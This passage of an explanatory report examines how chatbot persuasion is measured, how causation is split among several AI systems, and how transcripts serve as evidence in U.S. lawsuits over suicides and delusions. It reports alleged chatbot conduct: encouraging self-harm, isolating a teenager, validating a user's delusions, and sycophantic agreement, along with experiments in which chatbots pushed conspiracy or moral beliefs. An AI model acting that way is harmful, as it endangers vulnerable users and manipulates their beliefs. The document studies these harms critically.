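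They also tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and asking how much they would donate to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, AI raised donations by about 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when people made a new donation decision about four and a half months later. So a lasting change in Mira's opinion of the supplement would not by itself establish that the chatbot caused her to stop treatment.

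Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart. An investigator reading Mira's log should therefore not assume that she recognized a claim as false just because it was.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, studied Americans who already believed a conspiracy theory. In an experiment with 903 people, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale after an AI argued against the theory in a conversation. It fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed cats and dogs, firefighters or the American medical system instead. A single tailored message had an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect.

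In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the AI's instructions. Telling it to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference, though the experiment could detect only large differences. Telling it to avoid facts and reasoning cut the average fall in belief from 10.9 points to 3.8. The results still suggest that chatbot C could have influenced Mira without being instructed to, perhaps with one long reply.

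Chatbots can also strengthen false beliefs. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The standard version had similar effects. There was no comparison group without persuasion, though the researchers note that people in such groups barely changed their beliefs in earlier studies.

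The AI argued for a theory, then corrected its false claims in another conversation, and belief in the theory fell below its starting level. So if chatbot A corrected something that chatbot C had told Mira, A could have undone the damage. An investigator with only C's log would then overestimate C's lasting effect.

The experiment that comes closest to measuring a change in values is much smaller. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to change the rating, and four with a neutral chatbot that avoided discussing morality. For the scenarios discussed with the first chatbot, low ratings rose from an average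 of 3.2 to 4.4 straight after the chat and 4.7 after 14 to 16 days, while high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Ratings of the scenarios discussed with the neutral chatbot hardly changed.

Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the difference between the immediate and later ratings was not statistically significant. The design also makes the chatbot's effect hard to isolate, because the chatbot pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral scenarios averaged about 5.5, so upward and downward drift there could have cancelled out. Teng and colleagues report that a further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation, but with only 47 people at the follow-up, the result needs a larger replication.

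### Why short trials do not settle eighteen months

Two other studies help show how long such effects last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) measured British adults' political views again after a month. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people for two weeks and concerns a trait, roughly the readiness to accept that one may be wrong.

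| What the chat changed | Time to follow-up | Effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments (Teng and colleagues) | 14 to 16 days | All of it |
| Intellectual humility | 14 days | All of it |
| Political views (*Levers*) | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Conspiracy beliefs (a 2024 study that *Just the Facts* cites) | 2 months | Almost all of it |
| Policy attitudes (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |

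The rows don't form a single curve because the subjects, models and methods differ. Fading may not be unique to AI. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), a conversation with an AI tutor initially corrected mistaken beliefs better than a textbook did. Two months later the tutor's advantage had shrunk, though both groups were still doing better than the control group.

Mira talked to chatbot C about four times a week, so the more important question is what happens when conversations repeat. Suppose each conversation moves her belief by *e* points, and a share *r* of the accumulated shift remains when the next one begins. After many conversations, the total shift approaches:

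```
e / (1 − r)
```

If each conversation adds 10 points and 40% of the shift survives a month, the shift would level off at about 17 points with monthly conversations and about 49 with weekly ones. But if later conversations only repeat arguments she has already heard, each might just restore what had faded, and the shift would never exceed 10 points. The short trials are compatible with all three outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

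The formula also assumes that the effect fades at a constant rate, which may be wrong. If only 40% survived each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months, but in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments about 14% of the effect remained after a median of ten months. Part of a shift may fade quickly while the rest stays.

A chatbot could also influence Mira indirectly over months. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* argues that any one distorted judgment may be less dangerous in the long term than gradual changes to the relationships that would normally correct it. If Mira came to find her husband's objections tiresome because chatbot C was so agreeable, she would hear fewer of them. A study based on a 14-minute conversation about government policy can't measure this kind of gradual change.

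### From a group to one person

Suppose researchers ran a good long trial anyway. Of the people who used a chatbot like C, 30% came to believe that the supplement could replace their treatment, compared with 20% of those who didn't use it. Out of every 100 users, 30 adopted the belief and about 20 would have done so anyway, so the chatbot accounts for the other 10. If the investigator knows only that Mira used the chatbot and adopted the belief, the probability of causation is:

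```
(0.30 − 0.20) / 0.30 = 1/3
```

In this example the chatbot increases the number of believers by half, which is a fairly large effect, but any particular believer would probably have believed without it. The probability that the chatbot made the difference for a given believer exceeds one half only if exposure more than doubles the rate of belief, here to over 40%. A provider could therefore be responsible for thousands of false beliefs even though no single user could meet a "more likely than not" standard from these figures alone.

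Other results can give a much higher probability. In the 903-person experiment in *Just the Facts*, 23.1% of those who started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after the AI argued with them, compared with 1.5% in the control group. By the same formula, about 93% of the people who crossed over would not have done so without the conversation, at least in the few minutes the experiment covered.

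The formula assumes that there is no confounding, which is why the rates should ideally come from an experiment. It also assumes that the chatbot dissuaded nobody who would otherwise have believed. If it persuaded 15 people in every 100 and dissuaded 5, the rates would still be 30% and 20%, but 15 of the 30 believers would owe their belief to the chatbot, and the probability would be one half. It could even have persuaded all 30 and dissuaded 20 others, which would make the probability one. Without the second assumption, the same two rates are therefore compatible with any probability from one third to one.

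People sometimes move away from what an AI tells them. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people AI answers to factual questions and AI comments on opinions. In surprisingly many trials, people moved against the AI's position, often because they had misread it. A patient could similarly read an enthusiastic reply about the supplement, find it suspicious, and stay with her doctor's advice.

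Timing can also hide influence. If a chatbot only leads people to a belief sooner than they would have reached it anyway, the two groups may look identical after eighteen months. The formula would then give zero, even though some users had gone without treatment for an extra year. The investigator should therefore compare the rates at several dates.

A further difficulty is deciding which group Mira belongs to. Suppose that three in eight people in both groups distrusted doctors before the trial began:

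| People | Adopted the belief with the chatbot | Adopted it without | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| Those who already distrusted doctors | 60% | 50% | 17% |
| Those who did not | 12% | 2% | 83% |

The chatbot adds 10 percentage points in every row, but the probability of causation ranges from 17% to 83%. Provider C would point to the stored note that Mira distrusts doctors and argue for 17%. Her family would reply that the distrust began after the exposure. The investigator has to classify her by what she believed before the exposure, because the chatbot may have contributed to any belief that appeared afterwards. Her earliest chats and old messages to friends could therefore matter more to this calculation than chatbot C's worst reply.

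### Dividing the effect among several systems

Mira used several systems, so even a confident estimate of their combined effect would leave the question of each one's share. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a definition. They write about AI agents and the companies behind them, but it could apply to chatbots too. A party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given everything that happened, minus the probability if that party's part were removed and the rest stayed the same:

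```
κ(p, ω, τ) = Pr[ω | τ] − Pr[ω | τ without p]
```

Here *p* is the party, *ω* the harm and *τ* the sequence of events. This is a natural way to ask whether Mira would have been safer without chatbot A. But it can behave oddly when two systems are involved. Take two invented cases:

| Systems that Mira uses | Chance of the false belief if A and B reinforce each other | Chance if either is enough |
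|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B only | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the chatbots reinforce each other, removing either one lowers the chance from 0.50 to 0.20, so each gets a contribution of 0.30. These contributions add up to 0.60, although the two chatbots together raised the chance by only 0.40. If either chatbot alone is enough to produce the full effect, removing one changes nothing, so each gets a contribution of zero, although together they again raised the chance by 0.40.

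Hu and colleagues make each party's responsibility proportional to its causal contribution, provided that it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and assign the rest to institutions such as regulators and standards bodies. If either chatbot alone would have changed the person's beliefs, both contributions are zero, so under that rule the institutions would bear all of the responsibility. In a dispute, each provider could avoid responsibility by arguing that the other's chatbot would have been enough.

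Shapley values avoid this. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s to share the gains of a joint effort. The investigator adds the systems one at a time, notes how much each raises the chance when it joins, and averages over every possible order. For chatbot A:

```
Reinforcing:       A first adds 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10
                   A second adds 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30
                   Average = 0.20

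Either is enough:  A first adds 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40
                   A second adds 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.00
                   Average = 0.20
```

Chatbot B also gets 0.20, so the shares add up to 0.40 in both cases, as the method guarantees. The method also gives equal shares to systems with interchangeable effects and nothing to a system that never makes a difference.

Those properties seem fair, but choosing them only settles how to divide the effect and doesn't establish what influenced Mira. The equal result also hides that if provider A had fixed its chatbot, Mira's risk would have fallen by 0.30 in the reinforcing case and not at all in the other. Removal is better for deciding whether one company's precaution would have protected her, while Shapley values are better for dividing compensation.

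The method gives every order equal weight, whatever the actual dates. Mira pasted an answer from chatbot A into chatbot C in July 2025. If C's later replies built on that answer, an order that puts C before A describes something that didn't happen. The method also requires an assumption about what Mira would have done without A. She might have asked nobody, or typed the same question into a search engine and read the supplement seller's page.

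The probabilities are the biggest obstacle. Three chatbots, the search summaries, the forum agent and Mira's friend's chatbot can be combined in 64 ways, and nobody has measured the chance of a false belief under any of them. An investigator who reported that chatbot C was responsible for 23% of Mira's belief would be basing that figure on dozens of undisclosed guesses. It would be more honest to give a range and state which systems could have been sufficient on their own.

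### Records that would allow better estimates

The most useful addition would be a regular measure of what people believe. A log of Mira's questions can't replace this, because she may ask about a claim because she doubts it. Wu and colleagues distinguish a belief switch, where someone changes sides, from a belief shift, where they become more or less certain. Suppose Mira had rated the statement "the supplement can replace my treatment" at 20 out of 100 in her first month, 45 in the sixth, 55 in the seventh and 90 in the twelfth. A yes-or-no question would detect only the change from 45 to 55 and miss the other 60 points of the increase.

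*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) measured opinion change repeatedly. In four weekly sessions, 770 Italian adults talked to one of four language models about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each session, they reported how far the conversation had changed their opinion. The study assigned the models at random, so researchers can compare them with each other, but not with no AI, because everyone used a chatbot. The dataset includes only people who completed all four sessions, which excludes most of the 2,644 who registered, and those who stayed may respond differently from those who left.

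A study lasting many months would need a method for exposures that change over time. Suppose chatbot C's replies made Mira distrust doctors in the second month, and because of that distrust she used the chatbot more in the third. Comparing only people with equal distrust would miss the influence the chatbot had by creating distrust, but ignoring distrust would leave the comparison for the third month confounded. Epidemiologists face the same problem when a patient's response to one dose of a drug affects the next dose.

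One of their solutions is to give more weight to people whose behaviour was unusual for someone with their history. Suppose that, of 100 people who distrust doctors, 80 use the chatbot in a given month and 20 don't. Each user counts as 1.25 people (1/0.8) and each non-user as 5 (1/0.2), so each group counts as 100 people. The researcher does the same for people who trust doctors, and repeats the process every month. In the weighted data, distrust no longer predicts who uses the chatbot. The method works only if the researcher has recorded whatever affects both use and belief. For example, providers may know how often Mira logged in, but not that her drug was making her ill that week.

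Studying model updates can avoid some of these problems, because users don't choose when updates happen. Suppose the share of chatbot C's users who report skipping medical appointments rises from 10% to 16% after its November update. Over the same weeks, it rises from 9% to 11% among users of chatbot B, which didn't change. The update's estimated effect is the difference between those increases, or 4 percentage points. This assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, which might be false if a supplement was in the news and more of C's users were interested in it. It would be better for the provider to give the new model to a random half of its users first.

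Such a comparison estimates the effect of the new model relative to the old one. It can't establish what would have happened if Mira had never used a chatbot. The narrower result would still be useful, because provider C decided to change the model.

Replaying Mira's conversation could connect that result to her case. Hu and colleagues suggest estimating the quantity in their formula, which nobody observes directly, from replays and from tests that remove one component at a time. Suppose a replay finds that the update cut the chance of a warning from 90% to 40%, and a separate trial finds that a warning lowers the chance of adopting the false belief by 10 percentage points. The update would then have raised Mira's chance of adopting the belief by about 5 points (0.5 × 10), if she responds to warnings as the people in the trial did. Researchers could test whether adding a warning to ordinary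 health information helps, though they couldn't ethically tell patients to stop their treatment.

Even so, a replay starts from questions that the chatbot may already have influenced. Hu and colleagues argue that when harm builds up gradually, with no single event that stands out, the investigator needs to know how a person's beliefs and choices would have developed without the system's persistent influence, and that removing one party from one sequence of events is the wrong comparison. In their view, the investigator has to compare how beliefs and choices diverge over time across many people, which can't be done by auditing interactions one at a time.

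They are probably right about this, though they argue for it and don't test it. Their experiments concern agents that fail at tasks such as navigating a website, and the programs they built predict those failures but don't measure anyone's beliefs. To protect users' records, providers could run such a comparison themselves, under an outside auditor, and release only the rates for exposed and unexposed users. Mira's investigator needs those two rates to calculate a probability of causation.

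## Using chatbot transcripts in lawsuits over self-harm

Courts have to decide cases without those rates. Since October 2024, families in the United States have sued chatbot companies over the deaths of relatives who had confided in a chatbot, and they rely heavily on the chats as evidence. Most of the deaths were suicides. The people who could best explain what the chatbot's replies meant to them have died and can't testify.

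### Where the cases stand

Megan Garcia brought the first of these suits, against Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. In May 2025 the judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead. According to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, the case settled before the court reached the merits, so the court made no finding on whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

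Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died that April. Seven more suits followed on 6 November, four from families of people who had died and three from adults who say ChatGPT caused them delusions or other psychological harm. OpenAI called the situation incredibly painful and said it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real support, according to Antena 3's *Compania OpenAI a fost dată în judecată pentru omor din culpă*, which relays a New York Times report.

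In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) put the pre-trial work of twelve cases from across California before one judge, although each case can still have its own trial. OpenAI supported coordinating the cases and the Raines opposed it. By August the proceeding had grown to 19 suits, according to the Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*. That month Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

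| Case | Filed | Court | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | October 2024 | Federal, Florida | Settled |
| Raine v. OpenAI | August 2025 | State, California | In the coordinated proceeding |
| Seven suits, including Shamblin, Lacey and Enneking | November 2025 | State, California | In the coordinated proceeding |
| First County Bank v. OpenAI, for Suzanne Adams's estate | December 2025 | State, California | In the coordinated proceeding |
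| Gray v. OpenAI, over the death of Austin Gordon | January 2026 | State, California | In the coordinated proceeding |
| Carrier v. OpenAI | June 2026 | State, California | Complaint filed |
| Florida v. OpenAI | June 2026 | State, Florida | Complaint filed |

Carrier is apparently the case a Canadian mother brought over her daughter's death, reported in Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. A state might prove this accusation with examples of what ChatGPT told people, without having to prove that it caused a particular death. Transcripts could therefore count for more in the states' cases than in a family's.

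No ruling reported by early December 2026 decides whether a chatbot caused a death. Most of the chatbot conduct described below is alleged, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

### From Adam's phone to the court file

Adam's parents found his chats on his phone after he died, so they didn't need OpenAI's help to read them. Garcia, however, told the Senate that she still couldn't see her son's last messages.

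The Raines' lawyers quoted from the chats to support their account of how Adam's relationship with ChatGPT developed. The family alleges that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him and became his "suicide coach", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

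OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the Raines' complaint contained only "selective portions" of the chats. According to PC Gamer, it quoted a few passages in its own filing and gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the judge and the parties can read them but the public can't. In December OpenAI said that the Raines wanted only a select portion to stay sealed, and that it would follow the court's decision. Until the court unseals the rest, the public can't check whether either side's quotations are representative.

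The parties disagree more sharply about sealing in another set of cases, which concern a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 rather than self-harm. OpenAI wants the attacker's full account history sealed because publication could affect the police investigation. The provincial government and the school district object that this would hide more than 29,000 messages and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas* (2026). The judge was due to hear a newspaper publisher's request to open the records on 17 December.

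Blacking out passages seems the better default where a family agrees. But a person who confided in a chatbot probably wrote about parents, friends and teachers who never agreed to take part in a lawsuit.

### What OpenAI draws from the full history

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT told Adam more than 100 times to seek help from crisis resources or people he trusted. OpenAI also argues that he had shown serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT, and says he told ChatGPT this.

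Like the counts for chatbot C, the figure of 100 referrals is hard to interpret without knowing how often Adam expressed distress and when each referral was made.

The same figure could also hurt OpenAI. If ChatGPT suggested crisis resources more than 100 times, the system had apparently detected danger that often, and the Raines can use OpenAI's count to argue that the company had every opportunity to step in. Adam's remarks about his earlier history suggest that he was already at high risk, which weakens the case that ChatGPT was the deciding factor, but they also show that the company's system had received this information.

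OpenAI also says Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted (MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025)). *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article, reports that OpenAI also claims those people ignored him, that he sought information elsewhere, including on a forum, and that he misled ChatGPT about why he was asking. The transcript can prove that he wrote about these events, but not that they happened as he described. If he misled the chatbot about his reasons for asking, a court can't assume his account of his family was accurate.

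In its filing, quoted by Futurism, OpenAI also blames Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's terms required a parent's permission and prohibited using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and accused OpenAI of trying to find fault in everyone else.

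OpenAI's argument that Adam breached its terms seems weak on causation, because a rule against a use is evidence that the company foresaw that use. Safety flags would be further evidence that it did. OpenAI could still argue that Adam bypassed safeguards that would otherwise have worked, and testing that claim requires the full transcript.

Defendants can also use full chat histories to show what is missing from them. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI points out that the attacker's average use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The plaintiffs count more than 29,000 messages in the same account history. The two totals evidently cover different things, so the court would need to know which messages OpenAI searched.

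### The logs behind the transcript

The chats on Adam's phone don't show which people or systems at OpenAI detected them. Plaintiffs in several cases make allegations that only the provider's internal records could confirm.

| Record | Allegation that it could test |
|---|---|
| Safety flags | OpenAI's software detected how serious Adam's conversations were |
| Staff reviews | A reviewer restored the account of a user whom OpenAI's software had flagged |
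| Model version | ChatGPT refused to advise Sam Nelson on drug use until OpenAI released a new model |
| Memory | ChatGPT stored Stein-Erik Soelberg's suspicions and built on them later |

Transcripts, flags and review logs provide different evidence of what a company knew. A transcript proves that the words were on the company's computers, a flag proves that software classified them as dangerous, and a review log could prove that an employee read them and decided what to do. Joshua Enneking, who died aged 26, asked ChatGPT what it would take for its reviewers to report his plans to the police, according to his mother's complaint. The chat can establish that he asked, but not whether any reviewer saw the question.

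Edelson, the law firm that represents the Raines, describes a stalking case in which a review log would be decisive. The firm alleges that OpenAI's software deactivated a dangerous user's account and a human reviewer restored it. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the plaintiffs say that two employees thought the attacker posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says it concluded that the case didn't meet its threshold for telling the police. The parties seem to agree that people looked at the account but disagree about what they should have done.

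Nelson was 19 when he died of an accidental overdose. His parents allege that ChatGPT at first refused his questions about drugs, then began answering them after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available. The parents therefore can't replay their son's conversations on that version unless OpenAI has kept it. A court may need to order a company to preserve the model along with the log.

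The lawyers who asked for coordination said that their eight cases all involve GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. Joe Ceccanti, for example, had reportedly used ChatGPT for years without trouble until that month, when he became convinced that the AI was conscious. If the logs show that the model version he used changed shortly before, his family would have a useful before-and-after comparison. But it would cover only one man, and other things in his life may have changed in the same weeks.

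### The chats that Suzanne Adams's estate wants

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT validated his delusions about her, as Fortune (2025) reports. It also alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand over his full chat history. Some of the chats are known because Soelberg posted videos of himself scrolling through them.

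The February coordination order left this dispute unresolved. It paused the cases until the new judge arrived and barred the parties from filing discovery motions, which ask the court to make an opponent hand over evidence. The parties still had to discuss disputed evidence with each other. As of early December 2026, no reported ruling had settled whether OpenAI must produce the missing chats.

Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court, and its lawyers have reviewed at least some of his chats. They say that when he asked for a clinical evaluation, ChatGPT rated his "Delusion Risk Score" as "near zero" (Hagens Berman's *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*). A dead user's estate probably has a better claim to the account than the estate of someone the user killed. But the victim's estate may need the chats just as much, because only the user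 saw them.

Some chats that Soelberg deleted may also survive, because his last months fell within the period when the copyright preservation order applied.

### Getting the chats into evidence

A judge has to admit a transcript before a jury can read it. Most of the suits are in California state courts, which apply the state's evidence rules, while federal courts apply the Federal Rules of Evidence.

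Authentication means showing that a document is what someone claims it is. California requires enough evidence for a jury to find the document genuine, and the federal test is nearly the same. Federal courts also accept a certificate from a qualified person who has compared a digital copy's hash with the original's hash. Authenticity is unlikely to decide the Raine case, because both sides rely on the same chat history. It would matter much more if a family had only screenshots of deleted chats, or if several people had used the account.

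Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts usually exclude it because the speaker wasn't under oath and the other side can't question them. California and federal rules both define a statement as something a person makes. In 2014 California's Supreme Court relied on this definition when it held that data from an automatic traffic camera was not hearsay. A chatbot's words may fall outside the hearsay rule for the same reason, although a court might hesitate to treat fluent advice like a camera's record of the time and date.

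A family can usually avoid that question. If a chatbot told a user that his relatives didn't understand him, his parents would offer the sentence to prove that the chatbot wrote it and that he read it, not that it was true.

The user's own messages are harder to admit as evidence. OpenAI wants a jury to accept as true what Adam wrote about earlier suicidal thoughts. One California exception to the hearsay rule helps OpenAI because it lets the defendant in a wrongful-death case use the dead person's statements against the relatives who are suing. Another exception lets either side use what someone wrote about their feelings at the time of writing. Neither exception guarantees that the statement is accurate.

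Evidence must also be relevant, meaning it tends to prove or disprove a disputed fact. California judges can exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as proof. A judge might admit a teenager's chats about self-harm but exclude those about a classmate's relationships.

California's rule of completeness is the closest thing the law has to a remedy for selective quotation. When one side puts part of a conversation in evidence, the other can introduce the rest on the same subject. The two sides may disagree about what counts as the same subject. For example, a long chat about philosophy might be related to later messages about death, or it might be schoolwork.

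### What the plaintiffs have to prove

Under California law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or if its risks outweigh its benefits. These tests apply only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court in Garcia treated the chatbot as a product because the claims targeted specific design features, but according to Mondaq the question is still open. The Florida judge in Garcia ruled at an early stage, when courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

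Plaintiffs prefer to challenge a chatbot's design because free-speech law and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's content, may protect its words. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* predicts that lawyers will copy this approach in AI cases.

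Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in a social media feed. A feed scrolls endlessly whatever its posts say, but a chatbot's excessive agreement appears only in its replies. The transcript therefore has to serve as evidence of how the system behaves, and one bad reply is a poor sample. In the coordinated proceeding, experts could compare transcripts from many users of the same model, which would reveal a pattern much better than Adam's chats alone.

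Some states also limit which injuries people can sue over. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims about gambling addiction because New York law required a physical injury for product liability. Under that rule, Mira would need to prove that missing her treatment had damaged her health, because she couldn't sue over her false belief alone.

California manufacturers have a duty to warn users about dangers they knew or could have known about. Internal research, complaints and safety flags are the best evidence of what a manufacturer knew or could have known. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can deteriorate in very long conversations, so a plaintiff with a long transcript could ask when the company learned this and whether it told users.

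The other duty is to alert somebody outside the conversation. California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI says this standard shouldn't apply to it because it is not a psychotherapist (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). In 1988 the same court refused to impose a duty to prevent suicide on church counsellors who were not therapists, which may help OpenAI in suicide cases. Families could reply that the counsellors didn't design and sell a product, or run software that looked for signs of danger.

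Nelson's parents cite a California law that stops a company from avoiding liability by arguing that its AI acted autonomously. The company can still argue that its chatbot didn't cause the harm.

### Whether a suicide breaks the chain of causes

California juries ask whether the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial factor but not necessarily the only cause. A defendant can't avoid liability just because the injured person was unusually vulnerable, so Adam's earlier risk factors don't defeat his parents' case, but they make it harder to prove that he would have lived without ChatGPT.

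Courts have often treated suicide as an intervening act, a free decision that breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. In 1960, a California appeal court said that a careless defendant is not liable if the person understood what they were doing and could have stopped, but may be liable if its carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. Liability is easier to establish if the defendant meant to cause serious distress or had a duty to keep the person safe, as a hospital can.

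Transcripts are hard to interpret as evidence of whether a user was in control. Calm, organised messages might suggest that they were, but people who are very ill can write coherently. Delusional messages suggest the opposite, though the delusions may have begun before the chatbot started to echo them. Psychiatrists will have to interpret the chats alongside medical records and the memories of people who knew the user.

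The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, has given an unusually clear timeline of his ChatGPT use before his death. They say he used it occasionally for almost three years, mostly for homework and hobbies. In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoic philosophy, and over three months it allegedly steered him towards nihilism. On 30 March he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later. His mother says ChatGPT could have warned her in that time. According to the family, police found no history of mental illness and concluded that prolonged exposure to AI-generated philosophical discussions contributed to his death (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)).

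If the log confirms those dates, it would be strong evidence that the troubling chats came before the crisis and that OpenAI's systems received a direct warning. It would be weaker evidence that the chats caused the crisis, because a teenager who is becoming depressed may turn to bleak philosophy by himself, and his family may not notice. The police finding could help, but a court would need to know how the investigators reached it.

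One transcript can also raise two causal questions. In April 2026 a federal judge let the suit by Soelberg's estate proceed even though the estate of his mother, Adams, was suing in state court. The judge reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A jury could find that the chats made Soelberg suspicious of his mother and still doubt that they caused his suicide.

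Survivors can testify about how they understood their chats, which a log can't show. Allan Brooks spent three weeks in May 2025 convinced that he and ChatGPT had invented a formula that could "break the internet". He no longer believes it. Although his memory may have changed since then, he can tell a jury which replies persuaded him, and OpenAI can cross-examine him.

### The cases that nobody files

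Lawyers choose cases with good evidence, and a family without a transcript may never learn that a chatbot was involved. The lawsuits therefore over-represent people who kept their chats, left their phones unlocked or posted their conversations online. Like the delusional-spirals study, they also start with people who were harmed.

Transcripts from lawsuits can make harmful chats seem more likely to lead to suicide than they are, because people who came to no harm have no reason to sue. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, discuss suicide in a given week, compared with 19 coordinated lawsuits. Some of those people may have received dangerous replies and come to no harm, and others may be alive partly because a reply helped.

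Even if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide, many people who die by suicide would have used it. At roughly the world average rate of nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide each year. ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population, so the number could be quite different, but it would still be large enough for lawyers to find disturbing transcripts from people who died, whatever the chatbot's overall effect.

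The lawsuits also leave out users whose chats a company has deleted or who used a mode that doesn't save chats. If those chats were worse than the surviving ones, the court cases would understate the harm.

This means that a lawyer can't treat many similar complaints as proof that the chatbot raises the risk of suicide, but it doesn't undermine a family's evidence about what a chatbot told their relative.

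### When the person used several chatbots

OpenAI's claim that Adam also sought information elsewhere raises this problem even in a case with one defendant. California's substantial-factor test helps a family even when either of two chatbots alone would have been enough to cause the harm, because neither company can avoid liability merely by blaming the other.

A family still has to connect each company to the death. In a 1948 case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards the same man, and nobody could tell whose shot had injured his eye. California's Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he wasn't responsible. A family with missing logs might ask a court to put the same burden on the chatbot companies. But both hunters had been careless and only one had caused the injury, whereas one chatbot may have responded appropriately, or all of them may have contributed a little.

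In California, each defendant pays damages for losses such as grief and pain only according to its share of the fault. The jury has to set each share as a percentage, even though nobody can calculate it from the chats. A defendant can also blame companies that the family hasn't sued, but it has to prove that they were at fault.

Suppose Mira sued provider C in California. C's eighteen months of logs would contain the evidence against it. C could argue that chatbot A had already turned her against her treatment, but provider A deleted the chats that might prove or refute this. Without them, it would be harder both for C to shift the blame and for Mira to prove that C made a substantial difference. Her case against A would be even weaker, because she has little left to show a jury. The company that keeps the best records is therefore the easiest to sue, which gives every provider a reason to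 delete chats early, at least until a user or a court tells it to stop.
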